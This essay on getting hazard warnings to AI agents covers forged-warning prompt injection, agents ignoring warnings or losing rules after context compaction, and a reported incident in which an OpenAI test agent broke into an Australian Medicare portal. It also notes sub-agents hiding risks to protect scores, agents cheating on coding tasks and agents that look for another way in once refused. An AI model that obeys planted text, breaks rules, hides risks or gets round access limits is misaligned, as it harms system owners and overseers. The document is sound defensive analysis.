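One defence is to train the agent to ignore forged warnings. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They made a second version of each ordinary task, keeping the user's goal but adding a hazard such as a deceptive pop-up, a phishing page or malicious instructions in a file. An agent could get full credit only by completing the task without triggering the hazard at any step, so it gained nothing by giving up.

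The final model had the best combined score among the agents compared on a standard test of computer use and a separate safety test. It completed 54% of the computer-use tasks, but 36% of the attacks in the safety test still succeeded.

This kind of training could also teach an agent to ignore real warnings. Kang and colleagues describe five kinds of hazard, and none is a genuine notice that the agent should obey. In the pop-up tasks, the right response is always to ignore or close the pop-up, so an agent that closed every pop-up unread would do as well as one that could recognise the fakes. Neither score counts genuine warnings that the agent ignored. Researchers could measure this by adding a third version of each task, in which the notice is real and carrying on causes harm.

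Boisvert and colleagues measured the opposite error, stopping without good reason. They had a second model monitor an agent and abort its task if it detected an attack. In their retail tests with GPT-4o, an older model, this guard cut the attacks' success rate from 34.8% to 2.0%. But with no attack present, it also reduced the agent's completion rate by more than two-thirds, from 51.3% to 15.9%. In airline tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the completion rate hardly changed, so the loss can vary greatly with the agent and the task.

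### Hiding untrusted parts of the screen

Seip and colleagues try to keep planted text away from the model that acts by dividing the work between two models. One plans and acts but sees only trusted content, while the other can read the whole screen but can't act. The planner's view of the screen starts fully masked, and fixed rules then uncover the parts that only the operator of the website or program can change. Forum posts, emails and chat messages stay hidden.

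If the rules miss something trustworthy, the planner loses useful information, but an attacker gains nothing. The researchers accept this loss to keep attacks out. In one set of tests, no attack succeeded, and their agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design with the same underlying model.

When the planner needs a value from the hidden part, such as the name of a software package in a forum post, the system checks it against an expected value worked out from trusted sources alone. The hidden text can't influence the expected value, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value of his choice accepted.

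This design can also hide genuine warnings. If a colleague writes in a chat, "Stop, I'm restoring the database", the planner won't see it, because other people can write in the chat. A new kind of warning box might also stay masked because no rule covers it yet. Asking the user to judge each hidden message would help at first, but Seip and colleagues point out that people who get many such requests start approving them without looking. Sending real warnings through a separate authenticated channel that the planner can always see would be safer.

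### Less proof for a pause

Some real warnings will still arrive by other routes. How much proof an actor should demand depends on what the warning asks for. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, H the harm that obeying a true warning prevents, and C the harm that obeying a false one causes. Obeying is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

> p > C / (C + H)

Suppose an agent is about to delete old records when it receives an unsigned notice to wait because someone is restoring the database. If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a true warning does 1,000, the agent should pause even if the chance that the notice is true is only 0.1%. Now suppose the notice is to copy the database to a new address. If it is a trick, the attacker gets the data, which does perhaps 5,000 units of harm. If obeying a true notice still prevents 1,000 units of harm, the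 agent should be more than 83% sure that the notice is true before it obeys.

A sensible rule is therefore to pause briefly for an unverified warning, check it through a trusted channel, and take no other action in response. This might also work with the two-model design, where the model that reads the whole screen could send the planner a single signal meaning "there may be a warning". Seip and colleagues caution that even one yes-or-no answer can steer an agent onto a path the attacker wants. But if the signal could only trigger a short pause and a look at a trusted status page, an attacker could delay the agent but not choose its next action.

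The formula treats each warning separately, so it doesn't account for repeated forgeries. Because a pause needs no proof, an attacker can stop the agent permanently by sending a new warning whenever the last pause expires. The designer could limit pauses from unverified warnings to two minutes in any hour, which would cap the delay at about 3%. After reaching that limit, the agent should still check the trusted channel before each irreversible step. If it ignored further warnings, a forger could use up the allowance just before a real emergency.

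Polish railways already do something similar. Ireneusz Merchel, then the head of PKP PLK, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie polskim liniom kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and the driver contact each other immediately after a stop signal, and the train moves on within minutes if the signal was false. He said this caused short delays but no danger. But the ABW said that stopping trains on the Wrocław bridges had risked a major disaster. If the ABW is right, C is much larger than the harm from a few minutes' delay, and a driver should want more proof before stopping there. However, if the track ahead really is blocked, the driver has no time to look for proof, so the signal has to include it.

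## Delivering warnings inside a system of AI agents

A warning can get lost inside a system of AI agents because each agent sees only what other programs put in its context window. Suppose a company is moving its customer records to a new database, and an orchestrator has divided the work among 12 sub-agents. Each sub-agent copies a batch of records and then deletes the originals, once every 40 seconds. A monitoring program then detects that the new database is silently losing some of the records it receives, so every further deletion may destroy the only remaining copy of a record.

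The sub-agents carry out the deletions, at a combined rate of 12/40 = 0.3 a second, or 18 a minute. The damage depends on how quickly the warning reaches them and whether they then stop.

### From the monitor to the sub-agents

The simplest monitor writes the warning to a log file and leaves the agents to find it. Some systems make agents check for news at regular intervals. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that by default prompts each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If the checklist included the log, a sub-agent would find the warning after 15 minutes on average, and the 12 sub-agents would make about 270 deletions in that time. The delay may be longer in practice, because scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, though a later version of OpenClaw fixed part of the problem.

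The monitor could instead send the warning to the orchestrator, which would have to include it in the instructions it writes for the sub-agents. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill in 33 commercial models. Each model received a list of roles, such as coder and reviewer, and a shuffled set of facts and instructions. The model had to decide which pieces each role needed, and in a second version it had to write the prompts. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave every role exactly the right information 62% of the time, and the average was 17%.

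The models often left out background that several roles needed. Depending on how the researchers had arranged the roles, the models omitted it for 12 to 39% of the roles that did the work and 17 to 45% of those that reviewed it. If an orchestrator omitted a warning from each sub-agent's instructions 12% of the time, independently, all 12 sub-agents would receive it only 0.88¹², or about 22%, of the time. But the omissions probably wouldn't be independent, since the same model writes all the instructions and may include the warning in all of them or none. An orchestrator might also omit an urgent warning less often than background. The study is good evidence that relaying information through an orchestrator is unreliable, but it can't show how often a warning would get lost.

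Adding a warning to new instructions doesn't help sub-agents that are already running. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which a sub-agent saw only the instruction it had received, not the original task or the orchestrator's reasoning. A sub-agent that started at 10:00 would therefore not receive a warning that reached the orchestrator at 10:05. Unless the surrounding software, often called a harness, can insert a message into a task in progress, the orchestrator must wait for the sub-agent to report back, or stop it and start another.

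Agents can make a related mistake with permissions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways agents fail when they work for different people or organisations. In one, an agent loses track of whether an approval or its withdrawal takes effect before or after an irreversible action. For example, a sub-agent that remembers having approval to delete records might carry on after the orchestrator has withdrawn that approval.

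### What sub-agents notice and don't report

One of the sub-agents might find the fault before the monitor does, perhaps because a batch of 1,000 records comes back with only 962. The other 11 can't see its reasoning, so they learn about the fault only if that sub-agent sends a message.

An agent that discovers a problem doesn't always warn the others, even when the discovery is simple. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that asked a sub-agent to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. A policy against automated access blocked the page, but the sub-agent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that the same policy blocked. *SHIELDA* (2025), on handling errors in agent systems, describes an agent that discovered a login needed a phone number as the username but never told its supervisor. The supervisor repeatedly submitted the wrong details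 and never asked what was wrong.

Nobody was harmed in either case, and neither shows how often such failures happen. But they suggest that an agent can treat an obstacle as part of its own task and overlook that others will meet it too. *EnactToM* (2026), a set of cooperative tasks in a simulated house, also lists failure to relay critical information among the reasons agents failed. In one failed task, the only agent that knew which kitchen cabinet to use was barred from the kitchen. Each agent could send only one message, and this agent should have used its message immediately to tell a partner which cabinet to use.

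An agent may also have a reason to withhold a warning. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a relay agent could hide a risk to improve its own results. If the company scored each sub-agent on how many records it moved, the one that found the fault would lower its score by stopping to report it.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested problem reports from sub-agents that had three parts: the state of the task, the change the sub-agent was requesting, and evidence from its tools. Removing any part reduced the success rate, and removing the evidence reduced it most. In the database example, the sub-agent would do best to report that it had stopped deleting, that the others should stop too, and that 38 of 1,000 records were missing.

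Evidence matters partly because an orchestrator may otherwise rely on its own memory over a sub-agent's report. In another example from *Lost in Delegation*, a sub-agent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and concluded that the sub-agent was wrong.

The company shouldn't count on the sub-agents to detect hazards. Ying and colleagues found that some models carried out many more hazardous tasks as sub-agents than when they received the tasks directly, so the lack of a warning from a sub-agent is weak evidence that its work is safe.

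### When a shortened context loses the warning

A warning that reaches a sub-agent may later be lost from its context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness usually has a model summarise the text and replaces the original with the summary, a process developers call compaction. The summary tends to keep what the agent needs to continue its task. An agent deleting records can continue without a warning to stop, so the summary may omit the warning.

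In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user told it to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a scripted message telling it to continue, which did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's instruction to wait.

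When the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This may be because a summary could change the task itself. In at least one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, which contradicted the repeated instruction.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern in seven models. The tests gave a model a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in full view, but after one compaction the models broke the rules 30% of the time. When Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of tests. Restoring the rule to the same summary reduced this to zero. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, because nothing else about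 the summary changed.

Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and found that the methods they tested kept only 17% of them on average. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries kept 81% of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions.

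The model that writes the summary probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models whose weights are public, while the real sessions came from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. In another of Chen's experiments, three models each continued from summaries written by all three. They broke the rules 7 to 13% of the time when GLM-5.1 had written the summary, and 33 to 93% of the time when one of the other two had. The length of the conversation matters too. In one set of Wang's tests, summaries kept about 90% of instructions from conversations of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and fewer as conversations grew to 100,000.

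The 81% figure is probably too high for hazard warnings. In the same coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, which include warnings such as "Don't delete the originals."

Repeated compaction makes the problem worse because each summary builds on the previous one, and nothing restores a lost instruction. Salle and colleagues also gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.4 after the fifteenth. The average summary lost 2.7 rules with GPT-5.3-Codex but only 0.5 with Claude Opus 4.6. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the study doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating. The experiments by Chen and by Wang and colleagues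 are better evidence of the effect on behaviour.

The harness can fix this fairly simply by storing warnings separately and adding them back after every compaction. When Wang and colleagues did this with users' instructions, more than 90% survived. Chen's version eliminated violations in the main tests and needed only about 47 tokens for each rule. At that length, 100 warnings would take up about 4,700 tokens, which is manageable. The harness should still remove each warning when the hazard ends.

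Chen also found that a rule was safe in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses leave out of compaction. When the same rule arrived in a tool's output, compaction raised the violation rate by 33 percentage points. A monitor that sends its warnings as tool results therefore exposes them to the same risk. OpenClaw already inserts certain files into an agent's context on every turn, and these could include a list of current warnings. But its agents can edit those files, so the list would have to be editable only by the monitor.

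### Agents of Chaos: a late warning and a circular check

Agents sometimes warn each other without being told to. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, could run commands on their own virtual machines, and talked to people and each other on Discord.

One researcher separately asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Later, the agents' owner reminded them to check their email and handle all replies, and both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug gave no warning until it had read Mira's summary. It then warned that the researcher was using the same pattern on both of them, starting with an ordinary research conversation and moving on to requests about files. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests.

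The warning was useful for the future but came too late for the file Mira had already moved. Doug had seen enough to refuse the request but didn't warn Mira until the owner's reminder happened to bring the two summaries together. A rule that agents must immediately report any request they refuse as suspicious would have removed that delay. Even then, the warning might have reached Mira too late, because the researcher had approached both agents in parallel. The researchers hadn't set out to create this exchange, so it shows that agents can warn each other but not how often they do.

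The same two agents later had trouble checking a warning. A researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly decided that the email was a trick. To confirm this, they messaged the owner's Discord account and received a reply saying that it still belonged to their creator. They treated the reply as proof, although an impostor who controlled the account could have written the same thing.

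One agent praised the other for also spotting the trick, calling it "good redundancy". But their agreement added little because both relied on the same account and ran on the same model. To check properly, they needed a channel that the supposed thief didn't control, such as a message to someone else at the laboratory. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often have no such channel, so whoever sets them up has to provide one.

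When agents can talk freely, shared channels can spread unsafe plans as well as warnings. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in detail. A warning channel should therefore carry short messages in a fixed format and not general conversation.

### SafetyALFRED: delivered warnings that didn't lead to action

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning from one agent changes what another does. The researchers placed six kinds of hazard, such as a phone in a sink or an unattended stove, in 30 simulated kitchens. A model had to complete a household task, removing any hazard before it continued. At each step it received a view of the scene and the correct history of earlier actions, so an early mistake couldn't keep it from encountering the hazard. In a separate test, the model only had to look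 at a scene and say what was dangerous.

The models were much better at recognising hazards than at dealing with them. The researchers suspected that the task was taking up too much of the model's attention, so they added a safety judge, a separate agent that looked for hazards and reported its findings to the agent doing the task. The table shows the results for Qwen 3 VL 32B, which also received a written description of each scene.

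| Hazard | Identified in the separate test | Mitigated without a judge | Mitigated with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse | 75.7% | 0.7% | 71.1% |
| Property damage | 60.4% | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Falls and trips | 16.0% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Food spoilage | 9.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 82.4% | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| Fire | 99.5% | 71.2% | 43.7% |
| Average | 57.2% | 19.7% | 32.5% |

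The acting agent could deal with appliance misuse but almost never did so until the judge, another agent, pointed it out. On average, though, the model identified 57.2% of hazards and mitigated only 32.5%, even with a judge, so better delivery did not ensure that the agent acted.

Adding the judge improved the average result but made the results for fires and unsanitary conditions worse. The model recognised nearly every fire, so poor detection can't explain the fall from 71.2% to 43.7%. The reason is unclear. The scoring accepted only one corrective action for each hazard and required the agent to state that it was removing a hazard, so some of the failures may have been reasonable attempts to do something else. The judge's comments may also have distracted the agent from a fire it would have handled correctly alone.

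The judge could also cause unnecessary stops. When shown scenes with no added hazard, nearly all the models reported a hazard more than half the time, so an agent that stopped for every report would often interrupt safe work.

These results come from a single run of each model in a simplified simulation, and newer models may well do better. But a text-based test in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) produced a similar failure. The orchestrator received a warning from one sub-agent but still accepted another sub-agent's unsafe claims and let a harmful action go ahead. The first sub-agent had also sent an unsafe claim after its warning, so the orchestrator had conflicting evidence.

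A designer needs to know whether information is getting lost between agents or arriving and going unused. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates these two failures, partly by giving models all the information directly. If an agent ignores a warning even when given it directly, improving how agents pass it along won't help.

### Four designs compared

The company in the database example could deliver its warning in four ways. If a design takes *t* seconds to take effect, the sub-agents make an average of 0.3*t* deletions in that time.

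| Design | Time to take effect | Average deletions in that time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 15 minutes | 270 | An agent may never read the log |
| Message to the orchestrator | 60 seconds | 18 | The orchestrator may leave the warning out or pass it on late |
| Message into every agent's context | 11 seconds | 3.3 | An agent may ignore the warning |
| Gate on the tool call | 1 second | 0.3 | The gate must recognise every dangerous call |

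The 15 minutes come from OpenClaw's default interval, and the other times are assumptions. In the third design, the harness takes one second to insert the message, but a model that has already started writing a deletion request can't take the message into account. If writing the request takes 10 seconds, every deletion made in the first 11 seconds goes through.

The figure of 3.3 deletions holds only if all 12 sub-agents then obey the warning. When Wang and colleagues restored users' instructions after compaction, models chose the compliant answer to multiple-choice questions 93 to 96% of the time. If each sub-agent independently obeyed the warning 95% of the time, all 12 would stop in only about 54% of cases (0.95¹²). On average, 0.6 sub-agents would carry on and make about nine more deletions over the next ten minutes, which is more than the 3.3 caused by the delay.

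Wording can improve those odds somewhat. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents may ignore or forget each other's messages, or even read an instruction not to do something as an instruction to do it. "Keep all original records until the monitor clears this warning" is therefore probably safer than "Do not delete". Sun and colleagues also criticise prompts that forbid an action the sub-agent would never have considered. The harness should send the warning only to agents that can delete records.

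A gate sits between the sub-agents and the database and blocks every request to delete an original record while the warning is in force, so it doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, also argues for keeping planning separate enough from action that a system can check, delay or block an unsafe decision before it has any effect. With 12 sub-agents acting independently, an average of 0.3 deletions before the gate closes means that at least one would get through in about 26% of cases.

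The gate works well here because "refuse all deletions" is an easy rule to enforce. It would be much harder to write a rule for a warning that some customers' addresses are wrong, since an agent could use an address in an email, a delivery order or a report. A gate can also miss dangerous actions. If it covers only the official deletion tool, a sub-agent with command-line access might delete the same records that way.

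A refusal should include the warning and suggest what to do instead. A sub-agent told only that its request failed may keep trying, as the orchestrator did with the World Bank's website, or, worse, look for a way round the obstacle.

The company should therefore use a gate to stop the deletions and put a message in each agent's context so that the agents can plan around the hazard. It should also warn the orchestrator, which can give the sub-agents other work, such as copying records again without deleting anything. The company can still use the log afterwards to find out which records to restore. For hazards that no rule can describe, the company has to rely mainly on the message in each agent's context, and a person should check that the agents have stopped.

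### Calls already under way

Closing the gate doesn't stop a deletion that has already passed through it. If each deletion takes five seconds to finish, an average of 12 × 5/40 = 1.5 are in progress at any moment. That is five times as many as get through during the one-second update, so closing the gate even faster would achieve little.

It would help more if the database checked a second time for a current warning immediately before making a deletion permanent, as Kleppmann's storage system checks for old leases.

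Making deletions reversible is better still. The database could hide the records and erase them a day later, unless a warning is in force. The company could then recover even the 270 deletions from the log-only design, if somebody read the log within a day. Delays work for many kinds of action, including emails, which a server can hold for a minute before sending. They also extend the time budget, which protects against hazards that the monitor is slow to detect.

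If an action can't be delayed or undone, the harness should list every call that went through after the fault began. In the example, the new database may have been losing records for an hour before the monitor detected the fault. The sub-agents would have made 1,080 deletions in that hour, far more than during any delay in the table except the one for an unread log. Stopping the sub-agents is urgent, but somebody also has to check those earlier deletions.

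### Agents started later

Orchestrators often start new sub-agents as the work progresses. A gate covers them automatically because their requests also go through it. A message sent once to every running agent misses those started later, and the orchestrator may leave it out of their instructions.

The harness should therefore add the list of current warnings to each new agent's context before its first step. This list serves the same purpose as the list of warnings in force that a ship checks after entering a new area. The harness should also add it for agents that a sub-agent starts, since the orchestrator may not know about them.

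Agents that resume from a saved state need the list as well. Their old context may contain a warning that the monitor has since cancelled, or lack one issued while they were stopped. The harness should replace the whole list when an agent resumes, because adding new warnings to the old list would leave the cancelled ones in place.

### Agents run by others

The best place for a gate is usually the resource that the hazard threatens. Suppose a contractor's agent also deletes records from the old database. The company can't insert a message into that agent's context and may not know the agent exists. A gate in the company's own harness wouldn't stop it either, because the contractor's requests never pass through that harness. A gate at the database would stop requests from both companies' agents.

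The company shouldn't assume that the contractor's agent will ask about hazards. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes two relevant failures: an agent never contacts a listed counterpart that has information it needs, and an agent never rechecks a counterpart's claim. An agent that asked on Monday whether deletions were safe might still rely on that answer on Friday.

It is hard to say how common such problems are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers agents that work across organisations, notes that data on real failures are scarce and that most reported failures are dramatic and public. A warning that quietly failed to reach a contractor's agent would probably go unreported.

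If the contractor has copied the records to its own systems, the gate can't stop its agent from deleting those copies, because the agent doesn't need to contact the company's database. The company therefore has to warn the contractor directly. For requests that do reach the database, the gate has an advantage over a message. The contractor's agent might reasonably suspect that an unexpected warning is a prompt injection, but the database can still refuse the request.

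## Warning other organisations about hazards from AI systems

When an AI agent gets into someone else's system, the agent's developer may be the only one who knows. The owner can't guard against a hazard it doesn't know about, so the developer has to find the right people in an organisation it may never have dealt with and tell them about its own mistake.

### Who could use the warning

Suppose a developer learns that its agents occasionally look for another way in when a website refuses them some data. As with any warning, the developer should start its recipient list with the people who can still do something about the hazard. The times in this table are rough judgements.

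| Recipient | What it could do | How soon it needs the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own teams | Stop the agents, then search old records for other cases | Within minutes, if the agents are still running |
| Owners of affected systems | Close the way in, save their logs and find out what the agent read or changed | Within hours, because someone else may use the same opening |
| Deployers | Cut off the agent's access to the internet or suspend it | Before the next run, so usually within a day |
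| Other developers whose models may share the flaw | Test their own models for the same behaviour | Within days, or sooner if the flaw is already causing harm |
| The public | Change passwords, watch for fraud or stop using a product | As soon as there is something useful to do |

The owners are the easiest to overlook because they may have no contract with the developer and may never have used its products. They also lose evidence while they wait for a warning. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days can't use them to investigate an intrusion it hears about 83 days later.

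### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs payments for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, waited about that long in 2026. On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on the agency's Medicare statistics portal. The table uses Australian time, so it dates this to the morning of 19 June. Most of the entries come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament.

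| Date | Event | Days since OpenAI recorded the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 54 days before |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 0 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 29 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check | 30 |
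| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 34 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it | 38 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 41 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 43 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 55 |

The 22 September entry comes from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

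The longest delay was in detecting the intrusion. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of earlier training and test runs, and the agency hadn't noticed it. Albanese said the government would also investigate why its own systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI's decision to wait caused nearly all the delay between detection and anyone at the agency reading the warning. The inbox added only a day and a half to those 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before sending agencies a full report, but accepted that it should have passed on its early findings sooner. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the response "not good enough" and said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times'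 *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

Kwon's second remark is right. Services Australia could still confirm the vulnerability on 15 September, so the vulnerability had apparently stayed open for the 34 days since OpenAI recorded the incident. The agency didn't need a finished investigation to close it.

The agency was slow too. Its staff spent four days checking the report without asking OpenAI about it, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Some checking was reasonable, since a stranger could have sent the email, but calling OpenAI on an independently found number would have settled who sent it within minutes. The government also missed a chance to hear about the matter in person. Bot Mutiny reported that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and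 said Altman didn't mention it.

OpenAI's email was accurate, but it read like an ordinary report of a software bug. It described what the model had been able to do and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. A first notice sent on 12 August could have been shorter and more useful:

> Services Australia security team: restrict public access to the Medicare statistics portal and save its logs. On 19 June, an OpenAI model got in through a flaw in the portal and read internal files. The flaw may still be open. We are still investigating and will send an update tomorrow. Please call our security desk on the number on our website to confirm you have received this.

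OpenAI should also have sent this warning to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, so that a second organisation could follow up with the first.

### How the other notices compare

OpenAI's agents had reached at least four Australian government systems in June, and a further case came to light in New South Wales, where the premier said an agent had accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Kwon told the October hearing OpenAI had notified the state government within 48 hours because it now monitored its models in real time during tests. If that account is accurate, OpenAI was much quicker than before both to notice the intrusion and to decide to report it. Kwon also promised immediate notice in future, with regular updates, and a review of tests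 going back to November 2025, which may well identify more system owners who have not been told.

Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models, knew about an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI could have warned it. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For at least a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was, so it did not know whom to ask to stop the agents.

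News of that attack also helped other potential victims by prompting the OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion. The head of safeguards at Anthropic, a rival developer, told the hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Both searches looked for past incidents, but they show what a developer can do once it knows what behaviour to look for.

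### Laws that send the warning to a regulator

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting AI breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Some other places already have reporting laws, but most of these laws direct reports to a government office.

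Three of the four relevant articles in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The fourth, Article 55, covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Time limit | Applies from |
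|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Distributors and deployers; also the authorities if the system presents a risk | No fixed number of days | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | The provider or distributor, and the authorities | "Without undue delay" for a risk, immediately for a serious incident | Same dates |
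| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, the same dates as Article 20 |
| SB 53 | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
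| RAISE Act | Developer | New York State | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to two later dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date covers systems used in listed fields such as recruitment, and the second AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it should have little effect until those duties start.

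Only Articles 20 and 26 of the EU AI Act require warnings to go straight to organisations that can act. Under Article 20, a provider that corrects, withdraws or disables a faulty system must tell the deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer that sees a risk must tell the provider or distributor and suspend its use of the system. After a serious incident, the deployer must contact the provider first, which is sensible because the provider can warn its other customers. But neither article mentions an outside organisation whose website the system has broken into.

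Reports under the other duties go only to public authorities. Authorities can order a developer to stop and can spot patterns across companies, but an owner can't use the warning until they pass it on. Under Article 73, a provider may take up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Both could meet these deadlines and still take 22 days in total, only a week less than OpenAI took to write to Services Australia.

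SB 53 sets a shorter deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The warning still goes to an authority rather than to the person at risk, although the police can warn that person face to face.

The definitions leave further gaps. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion probably wouldn't have counted, because nobody was hurt and the files held no personal information as far as the government knows. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also based on serious harm, such as damage to health, property or critical infrastructure. A near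 miss that other owners could learn from can fall below both thresholds.

European data protection law shows that a law can require organisations to directly warn those affected. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. A law on AI incidents could likewise require one report to the regulator and another to whoever owns the affected system.

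### Australia's planned duty

Australia may have the chance to write such a law. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. One is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This requirement would be broader than a duty triggered by death or injury, and it would probably have covered the Medicare incident.

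EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the review itself creates no duty and gives no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. According to Williams (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the legislation would create a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cyber security incidents.

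A duty to notify the government would have worked fairly well for Medicare because the government also owned the portal. It would work less well for a private hospital or a bank, unless the regulator also had a deadline for passing on the warning. Even within the government, the news took nine days to get from one agency's inbox to the Prime Minister's office. Parliament should therefore require the developer to contact the owner directly and copy in the regulator. It should also make the government publish a staffed emergency contact for each agency, since a notice sent to an inbox that staff check once a day can go unread for a day.

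"Rapidly" also needs a number. A reasonable rule would give the developer 24 hours to notify the owner of a system, counted from when it has good reason to think its agent entered that system. The first notice could contain only what the owner needs to protect itself, with a fuller account later. Article 73 of the AI Act already allows an incomplete first report so that reporting isn't delayed.

### Telling other developers about a shared flaw

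An intrusion affects the owners of particular systems, but several companies' models may share the behaviour behind it, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same public text. A researcher who finds such a flaw in one model may not know which other companies to tell.

Software security has a long-established practice for such warnings, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the company responsible privately and allows it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before making the flaw public. If many companies' products contain the flaw, a coordinating centre can contact all of them and agree a single publication date. The best-known centre, at Carnegie Mellon University, has existed since 1988. Each publicly listed flaw also gets a unique number, so that everyone can tell whether two reports concern the same flaw.

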